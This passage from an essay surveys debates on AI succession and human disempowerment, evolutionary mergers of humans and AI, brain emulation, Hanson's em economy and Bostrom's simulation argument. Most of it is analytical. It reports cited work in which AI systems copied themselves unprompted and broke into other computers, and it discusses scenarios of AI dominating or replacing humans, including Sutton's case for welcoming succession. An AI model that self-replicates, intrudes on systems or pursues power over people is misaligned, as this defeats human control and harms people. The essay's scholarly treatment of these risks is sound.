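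The case requires machines that care about humans enough to spare them a little but not enough to share power with them. That is a fairly narrow range, as a commenter also observes, and there's no obvious reason the machines' values would stay within it for as long as humans lasted. Human attitudes to endangered species do fall within it, since people spend a little to save some animals but never consider giving them a vote.

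Humans with modest resources and no control over the machines might still have long, healthy lives and any comfort those resources could buy. They couldn't grow into minds comparable to the ones in charge, because they wouldn't have enough matter and energy. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* compares human participation in future decisions to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. The comparison also weakens the paper's argument, because a ten-year-old grows up and a court can remove a bad guardian in the meantime, whereas these humans would stay dependent and might have no such court.

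The forum author considers this outcome a huge loss and would rather wait, perhaps for 1,000 years, than create a rival that takes nearly everything. By Ord's figures for lost galaxies, a wait that long would take almost nothing from the far future. But it would be terrible for people now alive who hope that AI will cure them, and the pause would have to hold for forty generations.

### Those who would welcome successors

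Some people would not consider the loss of human control a loss. Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would in time go their own way. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession by AI instead of resisting it. People who hold this view care that intelligence and whatever is good about it continue, and they consider insisting on human bodies a kind of prejudice. Parents already accept that their great-grandchildren will have values they'd find strange.

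The analogy with children is incomplete. Children inherit from people who die of other causes, whereas machine successors might push aside people who are still alive and object. Parents also know that their children have feelings, but nobody knows whether machines do, and a galaxy of brilliant systems that experience nothing would contain no welfare. Even conscious successors could spend their time on things that would seem worthless to us, or to any reflective being. Sutton's argument also relies partly on succession being inevitable. If it is, that is a reason to plan for it but hardly a reason to be pleased.

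A more careful supporter could answer that only *worthy* successors count, meaning machines that have experiences and care about something worth caring about. Many opponents could agree to that in principle, but they would still ask who decides when a machine qualifies, and why humans have to be replaced when sustaining them takes so little of the Sun's output.

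## Whether humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual

Some evolutionary biologists think that humans and machines could merge in a fairly literal sense. Several times in the history of life, organisms that used to live and breed separately became parts of a larger organism, which biologists call an evolutionary transition in individuality. Nobody has observed one between people and AI. These biologists claim only that one could happen under certain conditions, most of which do not hold today.

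### How free-living cells became parts

Animals, plants and fungi consist of complex cells, which began as a partnership between simpler microbes. *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis* identifies the partners as an archaeon and a bacterium, perhaps with other bacteria involved. Each had fed and divided on its own, but once one lived inside the other, they multiplied together. A partner that harmed the joint cell then also reduced its own chances of reproducing, so natural selection favoured the pairs that worked best together.

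The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. They lost most of their genes (human mitochondria keep 37) and cannot live outside the cell. The archaeon's line gave rise to the nucleus, which holds nearly all the cell's genes. Biologists can tell which partner became which because the genes in each part still resemble those of living archaea or bacteria, as Rainey (2023) explains in a short viewpoint article.

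Multicellular bodies began with cells of a single kind that stayed together. A free-living cell can found its own line of descendants, but in an animal only eggs and sperm contribute to the next generation. A liver cell's genes therefore survive only if the whole body reproduces. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* lists some of the arrangements that keep parts working for the whole, including policing and bottlenecks. For example, each body grows from a single cell, and this bottleneck leaves its cells genetically nearly identical, so they have little to gain from competing, although some still do, as in cancer.

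Biologists call a union of relatives *fraternal* and a union of unrelated partners *egalitarian*. A merger of humans and AI would be egalitarian, but the word refers only to separate ancestry and doesn't mean that the partners end up equal.

### What a new unit must be able to do

Selection can act on groups as units only if the groups differ from one another, reproduce as groups, and pass traits that affect reproductive success to their offspring. Honeybee colonies meet these conditions because they vary and found new colonies that resemble the old ones. Human societies vary and compete but rarely leave daughter societies. When one society replaces another, the replacing society spreads but does not produce offspring societies. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, compares such replacement to grey squirrels displacing red ones in Britain.

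This makes the start of a transition hard to explain. Selection on groups can't have produced groups' ability to reproduce if it needed that ability to begin. Rainey proposes that the environment supplies it at first, which he calls *ecological scaffolding*. He imagines bacteria that grow as mats around the reeds in a pond, kept separate by the gaps between reeds. When a mat grows too heavy and sinks, a cell from another mat can drift to the empty reed and start a new one. The bacteria begin with no adaptations for life in a group, but such adaptations can evolve because the mats that last longest leave the most daughter mats.

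Rainey also reports an experiment on two strains of a bacterium that differ only in whether they glow red or green. The researchers placed mixed communities in 60 small wells. Every two days they kept the 30 communities closest to an even mix and used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start 60 new ones. After 35 rounds, the communities were still mixed. When the researchers instead chose the 30 at random, the faster-growing green cells took over every community. Outside selection can therefore keep two partners together when one would otherwise crowd out the other. Rainey expects that the strains would eventually evolve to keep the balance themselves, and models support him, but in this experiment the communities depended on the researchers to reproduce.

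### From dependence to shared descent

In 2023 Rainey thought people and AI could easily start evolving as a unit. For example, a law could require everyone to carry an AI device and copy its contents onto a new device for each of their children. Parents would then pass on both their genes and whatever their AI had learned from living with them. People and their devices would vary, reproduce and inherit together, and selection on the pairs would make each partner more dependent on the other. Rainey worried that a state or a religious group could use the copying step to add its own goals to the devices.

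Rainey and Hochberg (2025) argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, an opinion piece in PNAS, that growing dependence could by itself join humans and AI into a unit on which selection acts. A press release from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), calls the idea "still speculative" and lists the early signs they point to. AI already influences whom people marry and what work they get. People train AI, which then changes how people behave, and those who rely on it for memory and decisions may find it increasingly hard to manage without it.

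Rainey and Hochberg imagine a single worldwide system that does not reproduce but may rewrite its own code in response to feedback. In the most extreme case, AI would coordinate people's memory, behaviour and decisions, while people would provide bodies, energy and reproduction. They concede that the comparison with complex cells is imperfect, because AI did not begin as an independent line of organisms. People created it, so it is more like farming or language.

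A bigger problem is that a single worldwide system has no offspring and no rivals of its own kind, so selection cannot act on it. The biologist Deric Bownds, introducing the paper on his blog, treats different combinations of culture and AI as the competitors. These combinations vary, but the squirrel problem applies to cultures. Rainey has since made a similar distinction in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), writing that persistent AI systems change the conditions under which people evolve but stay "largely outside the domain of full Darwinian individuality" unless the human–AI combination reproduces. A borderline case would be a society whose institutions let people have children only together with a particular AI.

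### A part that begins as a tool

In the 2026 paper in *Comptes Rendus Biologies*, Rainey asks whether a transition could start with something a lineage produces from within, and calls this an *autogenic* transition. Most things that lineages produce never lead to a transition. An extra copy of a gene remains part of the same organism, and tools and languages change how people live without becoming part of a new individual.

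Transmissible cancers are his best example of a product that escaped. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and several kinds of shellfish, tumour cells have spread from animal to animal and now evolve as lineages of their own. The first cells came from an ordinary animal's body, so a new evolving population can arise inside an existing organism without an outside partner.

The comparison supports only part of the argument, though. These cancers became parasites and did not join their hosts in a larger individual. They also started out as living cells that could already divide, whereas an AI model can't copy itself without computers that people build and power. Some experiments with bacteria come closer to showing such a union, although only between relatives. Mutant cells that exploited a group ended up acting as its reproductive cells and so became part of its life cycle.

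Rainey sees two ways for human–AI combinations to reproduce. AI systems might evolve as separate lineages and form partnerships with people, or each child might inherit an AI from its parents. He thinks biologists could miss the second because the inherited AI would look like a possession. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that the paper gives conditions for recognizing such a transition if one happened, and doesn't predict that one will.

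### Would the pair reproduce?

A child who gets a parent's old phone inherits its apps and settings, which Rainey treats as a weak form of the transmission he has in mind. For selection to build on this transmission, the child's AI would have to stay recognizably like the parent's until the child had children.

Software updates work against that. Suppose a company replaces 10% of what an AI inherited each year. After 30 years, about 4% would be left. Animal breeders describe the effect with a simple equation:

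$$R = bS$$

Here $S$ is how far those who reproduce differ from the average, $b$ is the share of that difference their offspring inherit, and $R$ is the change in the next generation. With $b$ at 0.04, even strong selection would change the AI half of the partnership very little, and most of the gain would disappear a generation later. If most families also used models from the same few companies, their AIs would differ little to begin with.

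A law could fix this by protecting the inherited part from updates. But the law seems hard to enforce, because families would have to keep a thirty-year-old AI while their neighbours bought better ones.

Partnerships with self-replicating AI have the opposite problem. The AI might vary and reproduce very well, but it could do so without its human partner. The partners would form a new individual only if something tied their reproduction together, as sharing a cell did for the two microbes.

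### How fast selection could work

Even with perfect inheritance, selection on families would be slow. If one type of unit leaves a fraction $s$ more offspring than the others, the time it takes to grow from 1% to 99% of the population is

$$t = \frac{\ln 9801}{\ln(1+s)}$$

generations. The table assumes a generation of 30 years for people and, as a guess, one year for a company that can copy itself.

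| Unit | 1% more offspring | 10% more | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with inherited AI | 28,000 years | 2,900 years | 400 years |
| Company that copies itself | 920 years | 96 years | 13 years |
| Community in Rainey's wells | 5 years | 6 months | 4 weeks |

In 2023, Rainey expected selection to rapidly make people fully dependent on their AI. That looks doubtful if selection acts among families, unless families with the wrong AI had hardly any children. AI companies now replace their models several times a year, so AI would have changed beyond recognition long before selection had much effect on human-AI pairs. Habit or law could make people completely dependent within a few decades, but that would not be evolution by natural selection.

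### Dependence alone

Farming shows that species can depend on each other without becoming one evolutionary individual. Most people alive would starve without it, and domesticated wheat needs people to sow it. Dairy farming changed human genes, because adults who could digest milk left more children. But people and cows are still not one individual, since each has its own offspring and selection can favour a trait in one without the other. Greater reliance on AI could likewise change both humans and AI without making them one individual.

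Rainey considers a related objection, that AI is no more special than a hammer, which people also depend on and keep improving. He answers that AI learns from its user and responds immediately, so dependence can develop much faster. That difference is real, but faster dependence does not provide inheritance. An AI that learned everything it needed from its new owner might get very little from the owner's parents.

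Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, distinguishes the unit that selection acts on from the unit that thinks. Many biological collectives reproduce together without having a mind, and a person and an AI could think together very closely without reproducing together. Shi describes five levels of integration, from ordinary tool use to a shared system of memory and judgement. A navigation app can rank near the bottom even if it is indispensable. At the highest level, which Shi lists as "not established", a person's recollections would alter the AI's record, which would in turn change what the person later remembered, and both would draw on the result across many kinds of task.

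### Companies as the units

An organization may be a better candidate than a person. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt argues that businesses rarely reproduce because training people and transferring a way of working costs so much. If AI agents held a company's knowledge and routines, the company could copy them, hire new staff where it needed humans, and produce a working offspring. Companies that earned too little could not afford to copy themselves. Schönfeldt presents this as a preliminary theoretical analysis. Rainey, who credits Schönfeldt for ideas about business structures, adds that these companies would probably select, train and keep people according to how well they followed the AI's routines.

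This version handles reproduction and timescale much better than inherited phones do, but the human part is not inherited. Each new company recruits people whom other people have raised. An employee whose company fails can have as many children as before, whereas the parts of a body or a complex cell share the fate of the whole. The evolving population looks more like a set of AI-run routines that use human labour. Competition could still make those workplaces very unpleasant for the humans, and the routines could spread widely in ways that harm them.

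Other proposals don't require AI. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes one in which whole societies are slowly turning into crude organisms, and another in which closed tribes with their own cultures became evolutionary individuals more than half a million years ago. *Cognition spaces* (2026) treats pieces of culture, such as words and ideas, as the things that multiply. These once needed human minds to persist, but they can now also persist in language models, in ways less tied to human interests, which matters even if humans and AI never form one individual.

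### Whether AI evolves at all

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, distinguish AI that people breed, by choosing which versions to copy, from AI that competes in an open environment beyond their control. Today's commercial AI is much closer to the first kind. Szathmáry, who helped create the theory of major transitions, fears that AI evolving freely would "replace or at least dominate humans", according to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. In that outcome, AI alone would become the new evolving unit.

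The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks the three overstate how close it is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) cites work in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting and broke into other computers to do so. They also argue that, with the stakes this high, governments should plan for the worst outcome that experts take seriously. This argument supports regulation but doesn't show that the danger is near. The copying is better evidence, but evolution also requires the copies to differ in ways that affect how many further copies they make. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) points out that regulators have no agreed way to measure whether a system has reached that stage.

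*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* sets a stricter condition by claiming that computers cannot evolve to succeed us until they can replicate entirely without human help. This seems too strict, because viruses evolve very quickly even though they depend on their hosts' machinery to reproduce.

### Which partner would be the mitochondrion

If a human–AI individual did form, its human part might not be in charge. Rainey notes that selection acting on the combined individual would not depend on which part came first or made the other. Whichever part was better placed to coordinate the rest could end up in control, and humans could become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) likewise describes people as possible subcomponents of an entity that AI coordinates. Hochberg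 finds the prospect less alarming, since the parts also lost autonomy in earlier transitions, which produced more stable forms of life, but people who wanted to keep their autonomy would find little reassurance in that.

The analogy with the complex cell doesn't settle whether humans or AI would lead. In the usual account, the host's line gave rise to the controlling nucleus, and humans would be the host in a merger that began inside human society. But Rainey and Hochberg leave reproduction to the humans, and reproducing wouldn't necessarily give humans control, since an animal's brain directs its behaviour even though its eggs and sperm carry its lineage.

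A partner that is essential now may not stay essential, either. At least one single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, has lost its mitochondria entirely, after genes it acquired from bacteria took over the mitochondria's last vital function. Humans would be just as replaceable if machines learned to build and maintain themselves, and the previous section's economic models assume that machines will eventually do nearly all valuable work.

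Even if the hypothesis came fully true, it would support only half of the claim that humans will be subordinate computations. In Rainey and Hochberg's account, the AI does the thinking and people do the bodily work, so people would be subordinate but wouldn't compute anything for the whole. A self-copying company might keep some staff for their judgement. Those staff would be closer to subordinate computations, but they could still resign.

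## Human minds run as software, and the claim that we are simulated

A human mind running as software on a self-copying company's computers might be unable to resign, unlike the company's staff. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec begins with people choosing to move into computers and ends by claiming that we are almost certainly inside one already.

### Moravec's argument, step by step

1. Machines do most of the work of settling space, because human bodies are badly suited to it.
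2. As unclaimed territory runs out, competitors get ahead by making better use of the matter they already hold. Eventually nearly all of it is doing computation.
3. People move in too. They start by controlling distant robots, then connect their nerves directly to electronics, and finally replace failing parts of their brains until nothing biological is left.
4. In this "cyberspace", people and programs sell their work for memory and processor time. Those that earn too little shrink and disappear, or merge with others.
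5. Humans do badly. They need a simulated body and familiar surroundings, and they have to pay for both.
6. To save money, they give up the simulated body. Then they buy better replacements for their own mental processes, until they are no longer human.
7. The superminds that now fill cyberspace occasionally think about the human past. If one of them recalled a person in enough detail, that person would be alive in the recollection.
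8. Even a tiny share of the superminds' effort would replay all of human history many times, with variations. The present moment is therefore almost certainly a replay, and probably one that never happened physically.

Moravec supports step 5 by pointing out that people in sensory deprivation tanks begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours. Step 6 applies only to people who have to work for a living, since someone who owned enough computing could keep a simulated body for as long as they liked. People who remake themselves don't end up subordinate, because they become much like the AIs. Only the replayed humans in the last two steps exist because something larger is thinking about them.

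Moravec also estimated how many people a cyberspace could store. He allows $10^{15}$ bits for a brain and a thousand times as much for a person with a body and surroundings, so a city of a million people takes $10^{24}$ bits. If the solar system has $10^{56}$ atoms and every hundred of them store one bit, there is room for

$$\frac{10^{56}}{100 \times 10^{24}} = 10^{30}\ \text{cities}$$

A galaxy of $10^{11}$ stars would hold $10^{41}$ cities, and $10^{11}$ galaxies would hold $10^{52}$. Moravec writes $10^{51}$, but this slip doesn't affect his argument.

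A more important problem is that storing a mind is much easier than running one. His solar system would contain $10^{36}$ people, but by the earlier estimate, the Sun's entire output could run only about $10^{28}$ brain-equivalents on conventional chips at room temperature. Only about one person in every 100 million could be running at any moment. Nearly all the solar system's atoms are also in the Sun, so using them for storage would destroy the power supply.

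### What it takes to emulate a brain

Moravec's third step requires a way to get a mind into a machine. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which produces the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which produces those outputs by reproducing the brain's internal processes at some chosen level of detail.

Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably fabricate a plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to specify its writer's brain. Moravec's superminds would have the same problem with anyone who left only letters and photographs, so most of the people they replayed would be inventions that fit the records.

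Emulating a brain involves recording its activity, mapping its wiring, and running a model of it connected to a real or virtual body. Mapping currently requires a dead brain. Technicians fix it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This method could at best produce a copy of someone who had died, and philosophers disagree about whether that person would survive as the copy. Moravec's part-by-part replacement would involve no moment of death, but nobody knows how to do it.

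The table uses Zanichelli and colleagues' figures for mapping and recording. The last column shows how many neurons researchers have recorded at the same time.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped in full detail | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All, in about ten individuals | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All, in both sexes | Tens of thousands |
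| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80% |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny samples from patients |

Brain mapping is getting much cheaper. The original roundworm map cost an estimated \$16,500 per neuron, and recent zebrafish projects cost about \$100 per neuron. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of the report's authors, describes a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years, and that human corrections alone would cost \$7 billion to \$21 billion. The essay argues that newer methods could do it in about five years for \$100 million, or \$1.43 per neuron. At that price, a human brain would cost about \$120 billion, compared with \$8.6 trillion at the zebrafish price. The \$120 billion figure is probably optimistic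 because human neurons are larger than mouse neurons.

### What a wiring map leaves out

A complete map still doesn't show how each neuron behaves. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the wiring map of a female fruit fly's brain into a working model with very simple neurons. In simplified form, each neuron follows

$$\tau\frac{dV_i}{dt} = V_0 - V_i + g\sum_j A_{ij}s_j$$

$V_i$ is the neuron's voltage. When it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. $A_{ij}$ is the number of connections (synapses) from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, with a minus sign if they inhibit neuron $i$, and $s_j$ represents the firing of neuron $j$.

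Only the numbers of connections come directly from the map. Machine learning predicted from the images which connections excite and which inhibit, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), a Russian article on whether a wiring map is enough to run a brain. The resting voltage $V_0$, the time constant $\tau$ and the threshold are the same for every neuron, because nobody can measure them in each one. The researchers tuned the overall strength $g$ by trial and error.

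Even so, the model works surprisingly well. When the researchers activate its sugar-sensing neurons, the signal reaches the motor neuron that makes a real fly extend its proboscis to feed. The model also predicted which neurons would carry the signal, and tests on living flies confirmed some of the predictions but not others.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a fly brain emulation to a virtual body that walked, groomed itself and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the published brain code is based on Shiu's model and that Eon had not released the link to the body, which is the new part. The company plans to emulate a mouse within two years. Asimov Press doesn't expect anyone to be able to finish mapping a mouse brain that soon, so Eon would need faster mapping or a model in which much of the wiring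 is guessed.

A map of a male fly's whole central nervous system followed in September. It has more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Hobbyists soon connected it to video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. The Beat Saber demonstration was trained on a single piece of music and made little use of what the fly saw. Others added so much trainable software that the fly's wiring hardly mattered.

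Mineault also explains why success with flies may not carry over to people. A fly's wiring is much the same from fly to fly and largely determines what each circuit does, while much of what a mammal's cortex does is learned. An emulation of a particular person would have to include what that person had learned. If learning is stored partly in the strength of individual connections, a map that only counts connections would leave out much of what makes the person who they are.

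Models of human brains are far cruder. Asimov Press describes a 2024 run at Fudan University that simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The researchers inferred the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes a different project that made "digital brain twins" of 6,986 people, each with only 90 regions, or roughly one for every billion neurons.

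Some of the missing information may come from chemistry. *Brain cell mapping lays groundwork for better treatments for conditions like dementia* (Huang, 2026) reports on an atlas of cell types and active genes in a region that makes up about 2% of the human brain. These data could help researchers infer a neuron's behavior from its chemistry, and wiring maps mostly lack them.

Recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain may be physically impossible, so researchers will need another method. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure determines behaviour in worms, flies and fish, where researchers can measure both, then applying the rules to larger brains. Nobody knows whether the rules will carry over. Asimov Press expects a human emulation within the next few decades, which seems possible for the brain's wiring but much less certain for the mind. Fewer than 500 people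 worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

### Hanson's economy of copies

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed account of what might happen if emulation worked. He assumes that emulations, which he calls "ems", arrive before any other kind of AI that could do most human jobs. An employer who has one good em can copy it in minutes, and each extra copy is profitable as long as it earns more than it costs to run. Competition therefore pushes wages down to that cost.

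Suppose an em's work is worth \$40 an hour, running it costs 40 cents, and the wage halves each time the number of workers quadruples. If $w_0$ is the starting wage, $c$ the running cost and $L/L_0$ the growth in the workforce, copying stops when

$$\frac{L}{L_0} = \left(\frac{w_0}{c}\right)^2 = 10{,}000$$

There are then 10,000 times as many workers, each earning a hundredth of the original wage, so their combined pay is 100 times as high. Farming populations also tended to grow until incomes fell back to subsistence, but that took generations.

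In Hanson's scenario, most ems are copies of a small number of exceptionally productive people, and many exist only long enough to finish one task. A typical em thinks about 1,000 times as fast as a biological human, so even at the speed of light, a message to the far side of the Earth would seem to take more than a minute. Moravec makes the same point about his cyberspace, where places seem to get farther apart as minds speed up. Biological humans can no longer compete for work, but those who own enough property live well on their investments.

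Ems would be far too expensive to run on current hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that modelling a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons need no more than that, a human emulation would use $3 \times 10^{16}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second. At Sharma's figure for chip efficiency and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost between \$3 and \$34 an hour. The emulation would also need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory, which would take 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest GPUs. If each GPU rents for \$2 an hour, an em would have to earn at least \$9,000 an hour to cover the rent.

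Hanson's result depends on several assumptions, some much safer than others. It doesn't require people in general to accept subsistence wages. If one very capable person agreed to unlimited copying, their copies could fill every job they were good at, even if everyone else refused.

Free copying is a less secure assumption, because governments could restrict it. If everyone in the example could have at most 100 copies, the wage would settle at \$4 an hour, ten times the running cost. Such a limit would be hard to enforce between rival countries, for the same reason that a limit on AI would.

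Hanson also assumes that brains are too tangled for anyone to redesign much, so his ems stay recognizably human. Moravec assumes that people can buy better parts for their minds, and in his account humans disappear under the same competitive pressure.

The assumption that emulations will arrive before purpose-built AI looks the weakest. Nobody has yet emulated a fly, while Claude already leads a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. If purpose-built AI arrives first and does the work more cheaply, most emulations would need a patron or property of their own.

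### Wolfram on what would make such minds special

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram doubts that turning people into software would make them computationally special. Wolfram (2010), in *Computation and the Future of the Human Condition*, bases this on simple programs such as "rule 30", which colours each row of black and white cells according to the row before it. A new cell is black if exactly one of these is true: the old cell to its left was black, or at least one of the old cells in its own position and to its right was black. From a single black cell, this produces a pattern so irregular that Wolfram's company has used it to generate random numbers.

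He concludes that nearly every system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations of equal sophistication, which he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence. The principle predicts that some very simple systems can run any program a computer can, and researchers have found several, which supports the principle but doesn't prove it.

Suppose people became patterns of moving atoms in a lump of material. If Wolfram is right, no abstract test of computation could distinguish that lump from an ordinary one. The first lump would be special only to us, because its details came from our history. He similarly argues in *AI & The Future Of Civilization* (Wolfram, 2016) that a machine could think as well as any brain and still have no goals of its own, because people get their goals from their biology and culture.

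The claimed equivalence concerns only what a system could compute if someone set it up in the right way, not what it actually does or how quickly. A thunderstorm may be as computationally sophisticated as a brain, but it doesn't remember its past or make plans. Even if Wolfram is right, an emulated person would differ from a storm in nearly every way that matters to people. His account of goals also allows for machines acquiring them, since AI trained on human writing inherits some of our history.

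Wolfram gives two reasons why future minds might be interested in us, although he doesn't claim they would simulate us. When death and scarcity no longer limit what people do, they may look to the past for purposes worth having. Ours is the first period with detailed records of ordinary life, so it would be an obvious place to look. He also thinks many processes have no shortcut, so you can only find out what they do by running every step. If human history is like that, a mind that wanted to know how a different version would have gone might have to run that version.

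### Bostrom's three alternatives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea that we might be simulated into a more careful argument. Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, which a journal published in 2003, calls a simulation of a civilization's whole mental history an "ancestor-simulation". He argues that at least one of these claims must be true:

- Almost no civilizations like ours survive long enough to be able to run ancestor-simulations.
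- Almost none of those that are able to run them do so in significant numbers.
- We are almost certainly living in one.

Let $f$ be the share of civilizations that reach the necessary stage, and $N$ the average number of ancestor-simulations that each of them runs. If $H$ people live in a civilization before it reaches that stage, and the same number live in each simulation, then for every $H$ unsimulated people there are on average $fNH$ simulated ones. The simulated share is

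$$\frac{fNH}{fNH + H} = \frac{fN}{fN+1}$$

If only one civilization in a thousand gets that far, but each of those runs a million simulations, the share is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. Bostrom defines $N$ as the fraction of advanced civilizations that run simulations multiplied by the number each of those runs. The table keeps $f$ at one in a thousand.

| Share of advanced civilizations that run simulations | Simulations run by each | Share of people who are simulated |
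|---|---|---|
| All | 1 million | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 trillion | 99.9% |

Bostrom thinks it's reasonable to divide one's belief about equally among the three alternatives, so he is much less confident than Moravec that we are simulated. He adds that if we ever started running ancestor-simulations ourselves, that would be strong evidence against the first two.

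Computing power doesn't look like an obstacle. Bostrom estimates that simulating all of human mental history would take at most $10^{35}$ operations. This limit seems too low, because 100 billion lives of 50 years, at the $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second he cites for a brain, would take $10^{34}$ to $10^{37}$. But the planet-sized computer he considers performs $10^{42}$ operations per second, so even at the top of that range it would finish in about 15 microseconds. Within the Landauer limit worked out earlier, a civilization using the Sun's full output could still simulate millions of such histories every second.

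Simulating the physical world would take little computing power if the simulators left out the Earth's interior, reduced distant stars to what telescopes can detect, and filled in microscopic detail only when someone looked. If a person noticed an error, Bostrom suggests, the simulators could edit that person's brain or rewind a few seconds and try again. This makes the hypothesis almost impossible to test, since the simulators could erase any evidence.

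### Whether computation is enough for consciousness

Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. He needs only a modest version of this claim, that reproducing a brain's processes in fine detail, for example neuron by neuron, would be enough. He says this version is widely accepted, but some philosophers and neuroscientists reject it.

The best-known argument in its favour, developed by Chalmers, resembles Moravec's third step. Suppose surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals. The remaining neurons carry on as before, and so does your behaviour. After the last replacement, you still describe the taste of coffee in the same words. If your experience has disappeared, either it vanished suddenly with one particular neuron or it faded while you went on sincerely reporting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds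 both so implausible that he concludes you would still be conscious.

The philosopher John Searle argued that a simulated fire doesn't burn anything down, so there is no reason to expect a simulated brain to feel anything. But a simulated calculator really does add, and the dispute is partly about whether experience is more like fire or more like addition. According to integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, experience depends on the physical cause-and-effect structure of the hardware. If so, an ordinary digital computer would have almost no experience even when running a perfect emulation of a brain, while a machine physically built like a brain might have plenty.

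We couldn't find out whether an emulation was conscious by asking it. It would say yes whether or not it felt anything, because it would reproduce the processes that make people say so. Chalmers's argument seems to me stronger than Searle's analogy, but it assumes that a chip could take over everything relevant that a neuron does.

If computation isn't enough to produce experiences, simulated people have none, so anyone who has experiences can conclude that they aren't simulated, however large $fN$ is. So someone who thinks there is an even chance that computation is enough should put the probability of being simulated at 50% or less, unless they believe that a theory becomes more likely if it implies that more observers exist.

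### Whether anyone would run the simulations

Advanced civilizations might ban ancestor-simulations because of the suffering they would contain, or lose interest in them. Bostrom points out that either explanation has to apply to almost every civilization. In the last row of the table, one civilization in a million running them is enough to make nearly everyone simulated. A ban also requires a civilization to agree that the practice is wrong and to be able to stop every member who disagrees.

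This argument is less convincing once we ask what simulators would want. A historian studying why Rome fell could use a rough model of armies, harvests and taxes, without simulating conscious Romans. An exact replay wouldn't be possible anyway, because nobody recorded the state of every brain. Wolfram's claim that there are no shortcuts applies to exact outcomes, and an approximate answer might be good enough. The formula counts only simulations detailed enough to contain people like us, which could be a tiny share of all simulations, though with enough computing power there could still be very many of them.

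### Whether we should count ourselves as random members

Bostrom's last premise is that if people can't tell whether they are simulated, each should treat their chance of being simulated as equal to the fraction of people who are. This reasoning is often sensible. If 999 out of every 1,000 hotel rooms have a hidden camera and nothing distinguishes your room from the others, you should assume that you're on camera.

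Someone could count the cameras in hotel rooms, but we estimate $f$ and $N$ from the physics and history of the world we see. If that world is a simulation, our estimates may not apply to the world outside it. Bostrom's defenders can reply that the argument tests whether our beliefs are consistent. If we believe that we are unsimulated, we should trust our physics. If we also believe that civilizations like ours usually go on to run huge numbers of simulations, we have to conclude that most people in our position are simulated. This reply seems right, but it shows only that we can't comfortably hold all these beliefs together, not that we are probably simulated.

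Moravec's version is harder to defend because his superminds may recreate only isolated moments. If most moments like this one are isolated recreations, our memories of learning about computers and brains are probably false, and those memories are our only reason for believing the argument. Simulations of entire histories avoid this problem because simulated people would remember things that had happened in their simulation.

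The formula also assumes that simulated and unsimulated histories contain equal numbers of people. Suppose one civilization in a thousand runs a million simulations of 100 billion people each, while the other 999 never reach that stage but last so long that each has a million billion people. Then about 9% of all people are simulated, but the formula gives 99.9%.

Counting simulated people may not make sense in some cases. The physicist David Wolpert's *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024) considers universes whose behaviour a computer could reproduce and which could contain a computer able to run any program. Wolpert proves that such a universe could simulate itself. The people in it would run a program that contained the same people running the same program, and so on without end. The inner version would lag behind the outer one, but Wolpert argues that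 all the copies would be equally real and that asking which one was you would be meaningless. That makes it hard to say what share of these people would be simulated. The proof concerns mathematical possibility and assumes a computer whose memory can always grow, so it doesn't show that our universe could simulate itself.

### Being computed and being controlled

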